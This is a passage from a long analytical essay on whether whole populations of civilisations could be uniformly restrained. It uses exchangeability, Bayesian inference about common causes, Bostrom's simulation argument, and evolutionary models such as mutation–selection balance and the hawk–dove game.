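De Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no outcomes is a mixture of independent sequences. This is equivalent to drawing a probability p once from some distribution, then having each member conform independently with probability p. The chance that N members all conform is therefore the average of p^N over that distribution. As N grows, p^N shrinks towards zero for every p below 1, so the chance of unanimity approaches the probability that p is exactly 1.

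Someone who believes that a very large population is unanimous has to assign a non-negligible probability to p being 1, or so close to 1 that the population's size doesn't matter. General uncertainty about p isn't enough, because under a smooth distribution like Beta(9,1), unanimity becomes less and less likely as the population grows. The obvious reason for p to be so high is a strong common driver, so the dispute becomes about how likely such a driver is.

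The theorem applies to infinite sequences and can fail for small groups. *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023) gives the example of a pair in which exactly one member conforms, and each is equally likely to be that member. The pair is exchangeable, but no mixture of independent choices produces it. Two civilisations might be like this if each would speak up only when the other was silent. Each conforms half the time, so if they chose independently there would be a 25% chance that both conform, but here the chance is zero.

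*Exchangeable Variable Models* (2014) notes that exchangeable members can be negatively correlated, as these two are, only if the group is finite. The theorem still holds approximately for a small part of a large group, such as a few civilisations near Earth if there are many more elsewhere.

The 8.3% figure also deserves some caution. According to *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* (2020), models of this kind make two assumptions that nobody can verify: that the group could belong to an infinite exchangeable sequence, and that the unknown rate follows a beta distribution. A different distribution with the same average of 0.9 could give a much higher or lower chance of unanimity.

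### Adding a common driver

Let c be the probability that a common driver is at work and makes everybody conform. If no driver is at work, the members conform independently with probability p. The chance of unanimity is then

c + (1 − c)p^N.

However large N becomes, this never falls below c. The table compares a 1% chance of a perfect driver with the earlier cases.

| Members | p known to be 0.9 | p unknown, all values equally likely | p unknown, Beta(9,1) | p known to be 0.9, plus a 1% chance of a driver |
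|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 9.1% | 47% | 36% |
| 100 | 0.0027% | 0.99% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | effectively zero | 0.10% | 0.89% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | effectively zero | 0.01% | 0.09% | 1.0% |

In a population of ten, the driver hardly matters, because chance alone produces unanimity about a third of the time. At 100, the driver accounts for nearly all of the 1.0% in the last column, though uncertainty about p makes unanimity more likely. At 10,000, the driver makes unanimity much more likely than uncertainty about p does. But a 1% chance of a driver still gives unanimity only a 1% chance, so a defender of the zoo hypothesis needs a driver to be probable, not just possible.

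A driver also has to be almost perfect to make a large population unanimous. Suppose it raises each member's probability of conforming from 0.9 to 0.999, which would be extraordinary for any law or moral code. A hundred members would then be unanimous 90% of the time, but 10,000 members only 0.0045% of the time. A larger population therefore needs a stronger driver, and a cause that explains agreement in a village may not explain it in a galaxy.

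### From observed agreement to a driver

The same formula can be used in reverse to measure how strongly observed agreement supports a common driver. Suppose we give a perfect driver a 1% chance (odds of 1 to 99), then observe 100 members of a population and find that all of them conform. A perfect driver makes this result certain, whereas independent members, each with a known p of 0.9, would produce it with probability 0.0027%. The result is therefore about 37,600 times more likely with a driver, which raises the odds of a driver to about 380 to 1.

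How decisive that is depends heavily on our knowing p. In *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) calculate how strongly the evidence supports a universal law when the rate without the law is unknown. If all rates are equally likely, n conforming cases favour the law by a factor of n + 1. If the rate instead follows a Beta(α,1) distribution, the factor is n/α + 1. With 100 conforming cases, equally likely rates give a factor of 101, which turns our 1% prior probability of a driver into roughly even odds. A Beta(9,1) distribution gives a factor of only about 12, which leaves the odds at about 8 to 1 against a driver. As Wagenmakers and colleagues explain, each conforming case makes the law more plausible but also raises the rate we should expect without it.

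Mathematicians have long argued about inferring "all" from "all so far". Zabell (1989) describes the early twentieth-century view of the problem. If every proportion of black balls in an urn is equally likely and the first m balls drawn are black, the chance that all n balls are black is (m + 1)/(n + 1), which is small unless we have already drawn a large share of them. Augustus De Morgan had pointed out a similar result in the nineteenth century. If 100 cases have all conformed and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the remaining cases conforming.

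De Morgan added that we usually have other reasons to expect uniform laws. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane built this into the calculation by giving the universal law a probability of one half before any observations. After 100 conforming cases, the chance that the next 1,000 all conform is then about 99%, compared with 9% on De Morgan's figures. The observations are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the probability given to a law beforehand. The statistician Harold Jeffreys made the same distinction. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) summarises him as separating the possibility that a population is "homogeneous on account of some general rule" from the possibility that there is no such rule.

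Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, objects that the size of this special probability is arbitrary and that we cannot infer it from the data. He is right that observing 100 conformers can't settle what probability we should have assigned before we saw them. But we may have other evidence about the proposed driver. Even without having observed an alien, someone who has studied how police forces work can estimate whether one could cover a galaxy, and their estimate would be rough but not arbitrary.

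Even when agreement points to a common cause, it may not be the cause we had in mind. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, consider witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up. They assume that in a fair line-up, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. In a biased line-up, such as one where the suspect is conspicuous, the witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect was initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Beyond a certain point, each further witness who agrees makes it more likely that the line-up was biased and less likely that the suspect is guilty.

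Gunn and colleagues connect this with an old rule of Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, which heard capital cases with 23 judges, had to acquit a defendant if all of them found him guilty. Unanimity among civilisations would call for similar suspicion. A shared motive might produce it, but fear of a powerful neighbour or a common technical obstacle would do so just as well.

### Reichenbach's principle and its exceptions

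The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated in general terms the idea that agreement needs a cause. Hofer-Szabó, in *The Common Cause Principle*, quotes his 1956 slogan: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause". For example, if both lamps in a room go out at once, we look for a blown fuse before we conclude that both bulbs happened to fail at the same time.

Stated precisely, the common cause principle concerns correlations, not single coincidences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains that two events A and B are positively correlated if they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Reichenbach held that one of them then causes the other, or both have an earlier common cause C. The common cause must make each event more likely and must also "screen off" one from the other,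 so that once we know whether C occurred, learning about A doesn't change the probability of B.

In Reichenbach's example, the leading man and leading lady of a travelling theatre troupe tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the entry's version, the food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on other nights, so each is ill on 17% of nights overall. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. Over many nights, this correlation shows that the illnesses have a common cause. On any one night when both are ill, however, there is about an 88% chance that the food was tainted and a 12% chance that they fell ill by coincidence.

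The limitation matters here because the silence of the sky is a single state of affairs, not a pattern over many trials. The entry gives a related example in which the British and the Japanese both eat battered fried fish, and both dishes go back to a Moorish recipe from medieval Iberia. The dishes have a common origin but no statistical correlation, so historians needed other evidence to trace the recipe. Similarly, civilisations might be silent for a common reason even if Reichenbach's principle doesn't entitle us to infer it.

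Philosophers have also proposed exceptions to the principle:

- **Trends over time.** Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, though neither affects the other and no common cause is apparent. Two civilisations that each grew quieter with age would show the same kind of match.
- **Conserved quantities.** If a 2-kilogram brick breaks by pure chance, one piece weighs 1.2 kilograms exactly when the other weighs 0.8. No earlier event screens off this correlation, unless it already determined how the brick would break.
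- **Overlapping events.** A dart that lands in a small circle also lands in any larger circle around it. The two events are correlated because one contains the other.
- **Quantum entanglement.** Measurements on entangled particles can show correlations that, on a common view, no ordinary common cause explains.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats most of the non-quantum cases as questions about the principle's scope, not outright refutations. For civilisations, the most relevant case is probably the match between separate trends. Overlap also matters if we count the colonies of one civilisation as separate members of the population, because their agreement may be a single decision counted many times.

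The principle concerns objective probabilities, but some correlations exist only in our estimates. When we learn that A refrained and raise our estimate of the chance that B will too, we may just be learning more about p, which doesn't by itself show that anything acts on both of them.

### Why silence is weaker evidence

The odds of 380 to 1 do not carry over to the zoo hypothesis, in which the Galaxy is full of civilisations and something keeps them all from contacting us. The calculation began with 100 members that we had observed to conform, and nobody has observed even one extraterrestrial civilisation. We have observed only silence, which we would also expect if there were no other civilisations.

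Suppose we start by thinking it equally likely that there are no other civilisations and that there are 100 within reach of Earth. If there are 100, we give a 1% chance to a perfect driver, which would make all of them refrain from contact. Without one, each refrains with a known probability of 0.9. Silence changes the probabilities as follows.

| Possibility | Before the silence | After the silence |
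|---|---|---|
| No other civilisations | 50% | 99.0% |
| 100 civilisations and a driver | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 civilisations and no driver | 49.5% | 0.003% |

The driver is still 380 times more likely than 100 civilisations keeping quiet by luck. But an empty sky is 100 times more likely than the driver, just as it was before we noticed the silence, because silence is certain under both. If we replace the known p of 0.9 with the Beta(9,1) distribution, the probability is about 92% for an empty sky, about 7.5% for luck, and 0.9% for the driver.

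The result would be different for someone who was already almost certain that the Galaxy is inhabited. If they had given the empty sky a probability of only 0.1%, a driver would be about ten times more likely than an empty sky after taking the silence into account. Their confidence would have to rest on evidence other than the silence, such as biology or the number of habitable planets. Crawford's proposed search for alien dust on the Moon could provide some of that evidence. If the dust showed that many spacefaring civilisations had existed near us, it would rule out the empty sky, and their silence would then count as evidence of a common driver.

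## The simulation argument and the weight of rare exceptions

Anyone who says that all extraterrestrials avoid contact has to explain why there are no exceptions. In the debate over whether we live in a computer simulation, even a claim that allows a few exceptions may be less safe than it sounds, because each exception might create an enormous number of minds, and so very few could decide the matter.

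The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of three propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level of development survive to become "posthuman", meaning that they acquire most of the technology that physical laws allow.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run significant numbers of ancestor-simulations, which are simulations of their own history detailed enough for the people inside to be conscious.
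3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right processes would be conscious, and he does not claim to know which of his propositions is true. Only the second needs a common driver. He writes that for it to hold, there must be "a strong convergence among the courses of advanced civilizations".

### How rare the exceptions would have to be

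Bostrom's formula for the fraction of people who live in simulations is

f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1).

- **f_sim** is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations.
- **f_P** is the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach the posthuman stage.
- **f_I** is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, or that contain at least some individuals with the interest and the resources to run a significant number.
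- **N_I** is the average number of ancestor-simulations that these interested civilisations run.

The product f_P f_I N_I is the number of simulated histories for each real one. In the formula, a simulated history contains as many people, on average, as a real one, so if the product is 1, half of all people live in simulations.

Suppose that a tenth of civilisations become posthuman and each one interested in running ancestor simulations runs a million. To keep f_sim, the fraction of people who are simulated, under 1%, there must be fewer than about 0.01 simulated histories for each real one. This means that f_I, the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested, must be below about one in ten million. If 99.9% of posthuman civilisations abstained, there would still be 100 simulated histories for each real one, and f_sim would be 99%.

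A million is a modest number by Bostrom's estimates. He estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take no more than about 10^36 operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second. Such a computer could therefore simulate a million histories per second. If each interested civilisation ran one such computer for a year, f_I would have to be below about one in 300 trillion.

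### Counting exceptions by what they produce

If every posthuman civilisation ran one simulation, f_sim in the example would be about 9%. It would be the same if only one in a million ran any, but that one ran a million. An exception matters in proportion to how many minds it creates, and there is hardly any limit to how much one exception could outweigh another. In the zoo hypothesis, by contrast, the first message ends the silence and the second adds nothing. A city's demand for electricity is also different, because each household makes only a small difference to it.

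The same reasoning could apply to other activities. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) considers a "terraformation argument" that either almost no civilisations become able to seed planets with life, or almost all that can do so decide against it, or we almost certainly live on a seeded planet. This argument needs extra assumptions, including that each civilisation that seeds any planets seeds many.

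Because f_I counts any civilisation with a few individuals willing and able to run simulations, the second proposition holds only if almost all civilisations have almost no such individuals. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, estimate how many minds one individual could simulate. A computer with the mass of a human brain, using a billionth of the computing power that physics allows, could run about 10^25 virtual brains in real time, roughly 100 trillion times the number of humans who have ever lived. They conclude that even if laws or taboos forbade simulating conscious beings, rare violations would be enough to make f_sim non-negligible.

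They also give a reason to think that exceptions might produce far fewer simulated minds. A simulation has to include people's surroundings, and it needs much more computing power if the simulated people build powerful computers, because the real machine has to do those computers' work too. Suppose simulations are nested inside one another and every level is alike. If the real computer needs ten operations for each simulated one, their equations imply that fewer than 10% of minds live in simulations, however many civilisations are interested in running them. Bostrom's FAQ suggests that simulators could avoid this problem by stopping simulated civilisations from using too much computing power.

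The argument also counts only those simulated minds that cannot tell whether they are simulated. In the comments on *are we so good to simulate*, a post by Katja Grace, a reader imagines that each original civilisation simulates 100,000 others, of which 100 wrongly think they are original. Most civilisations would then know whether they were simulated, but of those that thought they were original, 100 out of 101 would be wrong. Grace questions whether people deceived in this way would outnumber real people by so much. If she is right to, the argument requires considerably less uniformity. If each interested civilisation ran only ten deceptive simulations, one posthuman civilisation in a hundred could be interested and f_sim would still be just under 1%.

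*Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) reports an argument by the physicist Paul Davies that if there are many universes, neither extinction nor lack of interest would prevent simulated worlds, because somebody somewhere would surely run simulations. But f_sim is a proportion, and a larger collection of universes contains more real people as well as more exceptions. For an infinite universe, Bostrom proposes taking the proportion inside a sphere and letting the sphere grow without limit. On that measure, many universes make exceptions certain without making them common. Still, three posthuman civilisations might all abstain by chance, but infinitely many could not be expected to do so without a common driver.

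### Bostrom's two routes to convergence

Bostrom considers the possibility that advanced civilisations all come to regard ancestor-simulations as wrong because the people inside them suffer. He doubts that moral progress leads there, because it is not clear to us now that creating a human race is immoral, and we tend to value our own race's existence highly. Even if they all agreed, each civilisation would also need a social structure that could effectively ban what it considered immoral. Enforcement matters more than agreement, because a perfect ban would work even if half the population resented it, while one dissenter with a planet-sized computer could run a simulation despite near-universal disapproval.

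The other possibility is that almost all individuals in almost all posthuman civilisations lose the desire to run ancestor-simulations. Bostrom's argument against this is that many humans would run them if they had the resources, so posthumans would have to become very different from their human predecessors. He also suggests, in its favour, that posthumans may find many human desires silly. They might be so intelligent that simulating their ancestors would teach them almost nothing, and they could get pleasure with far fewer resources by stimulating the brain's reward centres directly.

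These reasons concern science and recreation, but there are other motives. Peter Jenkins, a writer on the law and ethics of simulations, argued in the Journal of Futures Studies in 2006 that a future society will very likely be motivated to create historical simulations and will overcome any ethical or legal obstacles. He mentions nostalgia, historical research, testing new forms of artificial intelligence and backing up civilisation in dangerous times. Direct stimulation would not provide a backup, though it might satisfy someone who wanted a holiday in ancient Rome.

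Running simulations is an instrumental goal that could serve many final goals, so posthumans would lose the desire to run them only if they had a better means to each of those goals. They might have one for some goals. A simplified simulation without conscious people could perhaps answer a general's questions, but someone who wanted their ancestors to live again would have more trouble finding a substitute.

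The number of simulations needed also depends on the motive. Preston Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, points out that a person who wants to experience the First World War needs only one or a few simulations, whereas a historian who wants to know what caused it has to run a very large number with different starting conditions. A civilisation that ran simulations only for the experience would therefore have a much lower f_sim than one that ran them only for historical research. This makes Bostrom's suggestion that posthumans would have little to learn from their ancestors more important here than his suggestion about pleasure.

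### Whether empathy would reach everyone

David Pearce, a philosopher who advocates abolishing suffering through biotechnology, defends a version of the ethical route on his website, HedWeb. He thinks the idea of an ancestor-simulation seems plausible only until we describe it as our descendants choosing to recreate Auschwitz, slavery and torture. In his view, greater intelligence would include a greater capacity for empathy, because failing to understand what others experience is an intellectual limitation as well as a moral one. He concludes that anyone who fully understood what it is like to be burned alive would not make it happen again.

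Pearce anticipates the reply that life is worth living despite its horrors, so a benevolent being might want to create more lives like ours. He answers that every simulation uses computing power that could have run a better world. If posthumans want to create happy lives, they should simulate paradises instead of our history.

The point about computing resources shows what a benevolent planner would do with most of a civilisation's computers. It applies less to one person with a tiny share of them, since on Bostrom's figures an ancestor-simulation needs less than a millionth of a large machine's power for one second. The argument from empathy has a similar gap. Pearce treats overcoming our intellectual limitations, including our lack of empathy, as an essential part of becoming posthuman, which makes all posthumans empathetic more or less by definition. But f_I depends on who has the computing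 power, and a callous individual with a powerful enough computer counts whether or not he is posthuman in Pearce's sense.

Pearce admits that his case is "long on rhetorical questions and short on definitive proof". He also allows that some of our descendants might conceivably run ancestor-simulations, but doubts that the people inside them would be conscious.

### Fear of termination

Self-preservation might be a more dependable motive than empathy, since selfish people have it too. In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris uses it to argue that posthuman civilisations would be unwilling to run ancestor-simulations. They could not rule out being simulated themselves. If they were, all their computing would ultimately depend on a finite computer in the real world, and running a simulation might overload it. Even if it did not, the simulation's inhabitants might run simulations of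 their own, and so on, until one exceeded the computer's limit. Beings closer to the real world might also foresee this danger to themselves and shut down any simulation whose inhabitants tried to simulate others.

One objection is that humans take terrible risks with nuclear weapons and the climate. Harris replies that these are largely collective action problems, in which each country may gain by doing what harms everyone, whereas a civilisation that refrains from simulating protects itself whatever other civilisations do. He adds that those able to run simulations would probably understand the risks best, and that an advanced civilisation's survival is some evidence that it responds to threats to its existence.

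That last point is weaker than it looks. Survival shows that a civilisation has coped with the dangers it faced, such as its own weapons. A civilisation in the real world faces no risk of termination, so it could run simulations recklessly forever without suffering for it. Its members would have only an argument to deter them, and no accidents or near misses to make it vivid. This is a problem for Harris. The restraint of these civilisations matters most, because no simulations exist unless somebody in the real world runs one.

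The argument also weakens as more civilisations act on it, because if almost everyone refrains, a civilisation has less reason to think that it is simulated, and so less reason to be afraid. Greene studied this instability with the case of Margaret, a computer scientist who can run millions of simulations of her own past. Her program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program herself. Running it is worth +1 to her if she is the real Margaret and −1 if she is a copy, and refraining is worth 0.

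Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how things probably are, given that the agent performs it. If Margaret runs the program, the real Margaret probably did so too, and she is then probably one of the copies, so she should refrain. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about, which here depends on how likely Margaret already thinks it is that she is a copy. The more confident she is that she will refrain, the safer running the program seems, but as she leans towards running it, it seems dangerous again. Some causal decision theorists conclude that their theory yields no stable recommendation for her.

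Greene thinks running the program would be irrational, and more clearly so in real life, where termination would be far worse than simulations would be good. He compares it with a physics experiment that had a 0.001% chance of destroying the world, which nobody would allow without an extreme reward. This difference in stakes makes the instability less serious but does not remove it. If termination were a thousand times as bad as a successful simulation was good, running one would make sense once the risk fell below about 0.1%. Fear of termination could therefore make simulations rare, then fade before eliminating them.

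Greene also considers that the technology might become cheap enough for lone individuals to use, including some who are irrational or do not mind dying. He replies that the same is true of nuclear weapons and destructive nanobots. If civilisations cannot stop individuals from using these, they go extinct, and Bostrom's first proposition is true. If they can, they could presumably stop simulations as well. But a government that watches for nanobots because it has seen the harm they do might not monitor every large computer for a danger that may not exist.

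Bostrom's 2025 FAQ contains a possible reply to both philosophers. Simulators could end a simulated civilisation that used too many resources without ending the individuals in it. Simulators curious about how civilisations behave once they can create simulations would also have a reason to let some of those civilisations continue. A posthuman who expected either outcome would have less to fear.

### How many people would have to refrain

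Opinions on the second proposition still differ widely. Harris considers it highly probable, while the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that we are much more likely to be simulated than not. Bostrom suggested in 2003 dividing our confidence roughly evenly among the three propositions. In *The Simulation Argument* (2009), he said he believed that we are probably not simulated. In the FAQ he gives each proposition some non-negligible probability, because he sees no very strong evidence for or against any of them. He declines to put a number on the third, partly because a number could suggest false precision.

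The reasons for restraint could work together, since fear may deter people whom empathy does not. Suppose a posthuman civilisation has a billion members who could each run a million simulations. Empathy dissuades 99.9% of them, fear of termination dissuades 99.9% of the rest, and the authorities stop 99.9% of those who still try. If the three work independently, such civilisations have one successful simulator on average, and about 63% of them have at least one. The true figure could well be higher, because people who care little about others' suffering may also be the ones who ignore risks and laws.

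If only ten members of each civilisation had the necessary resources, the same three obstacles would reduce f_I to about one in a hundred million, which is below the limit of one in ten million in the first example. Bostrom inferred from the second proposition that posthuman societies would not contain relatively wealthy, independent agents who have the full range of human-like desires and are free to act on them. A society in which very few agents control the computers would nearly fit that description without a billion people having to lose the same desire.

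## Natural selection: what it makes uniform and what it keeps varied

Natural selection can make agents alike without agreement or contact between them. Animals on every continent look for food and avoid predators, because those that didn't left few descendants. If selection works similarly wherever life evolves, it might give whole populations of civilisations a common motive.

Selection requires that the members of a population vary, that they pass their differences on, and that those differences affect how many descendants they leave. Fast rabbits will not become more common if their young are no faster than other rabbits, or if no predator chases them. A civilisation that never founds colonies has no descendant civilisations, so selection can act on its inhabitants but not between it and its neighbours.

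### What selection makes uniform

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson expects colonists around different stars to vary greatly in culture, language and body form. He expects much less variety in choices that would put a civilisation at a strong reproductive disadvantage. Differences in musical taste could last indefinitely, but colonists who decided against founding new colonies would soon be outnumbered by those who kept founding them.

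Selection acts on motives only through their effects. Hanson points out that crabgrass spreads without having any purpose. Creatures can pursue whatever purposes they like, but the ones whose purposes lead to the most reproduction will dominate the future. One colony might expand out of greed, another out of religious duty and a third to insure itself against disaster. If all three leave equally many descendants, selection does not favour any of their motives. It could therefore make expansion a nearly universal instrumental goal while final goals remained as varied as ever.

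Hanson gives the conditions more precisely in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), a model of colonists spreading from star to star. Their values must differ or be able to change, colonies must be free to act on them, and the wave of settlement must travel a long way before it meets another. He also assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, so the first ship to arrive gets it. The frontier then comes to consist of colonists who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, because everyone else has fallen behind. Life there is wasteful, and on average only one of the ships launched from a system survives to found a new colony.

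This uniformity applies only to the frontier, and the model partly assumes it. Hanson gives all colonies the same preferences and technology, then works out what those preferences must be if no rival could overtake them. The result describes a frontier where selection is complete, but not how long that would take.

### Why exceptions remain

Even when selection steadily opposes a trait, new cases keep appearing. Haldane worked out the resulting balance about a century ago. In this mutation–selection balance, mutation creates harmful variants as fast as selection removes them (Judd, Spence and colleagues, 2026, *Allele frequencies at recessive disease genes are mainly determined by pleiotropic effects*).

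In the simplest case, let μ be the chance per generation that a normal member's offspring has the harmful variant, and let s be the fraction by which the variant reduces reproduction. The variant's share of the population settles at about

q = μ/s.

If the mutation rate μ is 10^−5 and the selection coefficient s is 0.01, the variant's equilibrium frequency q is 0.001, or 1,000 exceptions in a population of a million. Each generation, mutation adds about ten exceptions and selection removes 1% of the 1,000, which is also ten. Stronger selection reduces the number but cannot bring it to zero. Even if the variant prevented all reproduction (s = 1), about ten new cases would appear in every generation.

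For motives, μ has to include everything that can make children differ from their parents, such as upbringing, persuasion and illness. In humans it is surely far higher than 10^−5. If one child in 100 abandoned their parents' restraint, and had a tenth fewer children as a result, a tenth of the population would be unrestrained at any time.

Some exceptions can also stay hidden. Humans carry two copies of most genes, and a recessive variant causes harm only in someone who has two copies of it. With the same μ and s, the classic theory still predicts about 1,000 affected people in a million, but roughly 61,000 others would carry one copy without showing it. Judd and colleagues tested this theory on 796 genes associated with recessive disorders, using genetic data from about 705,000 people. In nearly all of the genes, disabling variants were rarer than the theory predicts. A single copy seems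 to have small effects that expose it to selection. There is therefore probably less hidden variation than the classic theory implies, though some remains.

Harmful variants can stay much more common in small populations, because luck matters more when there are few parents. The wild Soay sheep of St Kilda in Scotland descend from 85 animals moved between islands in the 1930s. *Purifying and balancing selection on embryonic semi-lethal haplotypes in a wild mammal* reports three stretches of DNA that kill between a third and nearly half of the embryos that inherit two copies. In 1990 their frequencies among newborn lambs were between 19% and 32%. One has since become rarer, probably because of selection, but another has stayed roughly steady. Lambs that carry this second one tend to be heavier and survive better, which may partly compensate for the embryos it kills.

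Something similar could happen to colonies. If a ship carries a few dozen settlers, an attitude that is rare at home may be common on board, and their descendants may keep it for a long time even if it does them some harm.

### Mixtures that selection maintains

Mutation is not the only source of lasting variety. Selection itself can preserve a mixture when a type does better the rarer it is.

The standard example is the hawk-dove game. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) analysed it as a model of fights between animals. Hawks fight until they win or are injured. Doves only display, and retreat if the opponent attacks. Suppose the prize adds V = 2 offspring and an injury subtracts C = 4. The average payoffs to the animal named on the left are as follows.

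| | Opponent is a hawk | Opponent is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, which averages −1. When two doves meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize of 2 without a fight. A hawk that meets a dove takes the prize, and the dove gets nothing. If a fraction h of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 2 − 3h and a dove averages 1 − h, which are equal when h is one half. If either type falls below half the population, it does better than the other and becomes more common. In general, the stable share of hawks is V/C, where V is the value of the prize and C is the loss from an injury. If V is greater than C, everyone fights.

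At the stable point, every animal has an average payoff of 0.5, although the average would be 1 in a population of only doves. Selection therefore does not reliably produce uniform restraint, even when such restraint would benefit every animal.

An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that rare alternatives cannot displace once most of the population has adopted it. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, introduced the concept. Write E(J, I) for the average payoff to strategy J against strategy I. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, either

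E(I, I) > E(J, I),

or the two are equal and E(I, J) > E(J, J). The second condition covers a rival that does equally well while it is rare but badly once it starts meeting its own kind. In the example, neither "always fight" nor "always display" is stable, but "fight half the time" is.

Maynard Smith and Parker note that the mixture can arise in two ways. Half the animals may be hawks for life, or all of them may be identical and fight in half of their contests. The identical animals could all have the same motive and still behave differently from one contest to the next. Someone who saw only a series of fights and retreats could not tell the two populations apart.

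Different strategies can also do equally well under selection until circumstances change. Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting styles. "Retaliator" fights conventionally unless its opponent attacks dangerously, in which case it usually retaliates in kind. "Mouse" also fights conventionally but runs away from danger. Against retaliators, the two had the same average payoff, because neither starts a dangerous fight. But if mice made up more than 7% of the population, a strategy that occasionally provoked opponents to see whether they would back down could replace Retaliator as the most common type. Similarly, a peaceful civilisation might contain both people who are peaceful by conviction and people who have never had an opportunity to gain from aggression, and selection would not separate them until that opportunity came.

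The same pressures can have opposite results. Suppose one animal already holds a territory and another wants it. Maynard Smith and Parker show that "the owner fights and the intruder retreats" can be stable, but so can the reverse. Which one evolves depends on where the population starts. Some games have no stable strategy. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) describes a simulated population in which three strategies cycled without settling. Two civilisations could therefore evolve under identical conditions and still arrive at different customs, or a single civilisation's customs could keep changing.

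### Why restraint is harder to keep than expansion

Natural selection can leave a disfavoured minority at a low level but makes a favoured one grow, so it explains universal expansion much better than universal restraint.

Suppose that one member in 1,000 expands and the rest do not, and that expanding gives a 2% reproductive advantage per generation. The ratio of expanders to others starts at 1 to 999 and is multiplied by 1.02 each time. The number of generations before they are equal is

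ln(999) / ln(1.02) ≈ 349.

After another 349 generations, only one member in 1,000 is still restrained. If a generation lasts 30 years, half the population would be expanding after about 10,500 years. If the members are colonies that each take 10,000 years to found new ones, reaching that point would take about 3.5 million years, which is short compared with the age of the Galaxy.

In a simple model with random family sizes, a single pioneer with a 2% advantage has only about a 4% chance of founding a lasting lineage, because most new lineages die out by chance in their first few generations. About 17 separate pioneers would give even odds that at least one succeeds. A restrained population can therefore survive a few pioneers, but a steady supply of them will eventually overcome its restraint. If a million members produce ten pioneers per generation, expansion has better than even odds of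 taking hold within two generations.

Hanson uses a similar asymmetry when he argues that a few individuals are enough to fill an empty niche, even if all other life is uninterested. Imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, he writes, but competing peoples eventually explored instead. He therefore expects some of our descendants to colonise space even if most are content to stay at home.

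However, the advantage has to last for hundreds of generations, and interstellar settlement might not take that many. *Space races* points out that settlers in Hanson's model travel short distances, which allows many generations of selection, whereas long-range colonisation would involve only a few. Crossing 100,000 light years takes 10,000 generations in hops of ten light years, but only 100 in hops of 1,000. After 100 generations, our minority with a 2% advantage would have grown from 0.1% to only about 0.7%. A Galaxy settled in long jumps might therefore still reflect the preferences of whoever set out first.

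Expansion also has to remain possible for those who want it. Hanson limits his prediction to societies that allow many of their members to hold alternative views and act on them. He thinks that to escape selection altogether, a society would need a global government strong enough to control reproduction, economic growth and even the spread of ideas. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he says the mix of "personalities" among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate. So selection undermines voluntary restraint, but restraint might last if it were enforced strongly enough.

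### Falling birth rates and the Amish

Reproductive restraint is already widespread among humans. In the early 1960s women had about five children each on average. According to the United Nations, the average had fallen to 2.3 by 2024, slightly above the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population steady, and more than half of all countries were below that level. South Korea's rate was about 0.75. Birth rates have fallen in countries with very different religions and governments, often while people were becoming richer and could have supported more children.

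Small modern families are surprising if we expect evolved creatures to reproduce as much as they can. One explanation is that selection gave our ancestors desires for sex, status and the care of children, which reliably led to large families only before there was effective contraception. People may have much the same motives as their ancestors even though they now have far fewer children.

But the decline has exceptions. The Amish, a Christian group in North America who limit their use of modern technology, typically have six or seven children per family. Their population grew from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 400,000 in 2024, doubling roughly every 20 years. Immigration and conversion contribute very little to this growth. If the population kept doubling at that rate, it would match the present population of the United States in about two centuries.

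That calculation is not a forecast. The Amish grow because they have many children and because about 85% of those children stay in the church. At that rate, a couple with six children contributes about five members to the next generation. If only a third stayed, the couple would contribute two, and the group would only replace itself even with six children per couple. Those who left would mostly have smaller families, like the society around them.

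High fertility can also disappear from within a group. The Hutterites, another North American religious community, averaged about ten children per woman in the middle of the twentieth century but about half as many by its end, though they still lived in separate colonies. Selection takes many generations to make a high-fertility culture dominant, and the culture may change long before then.

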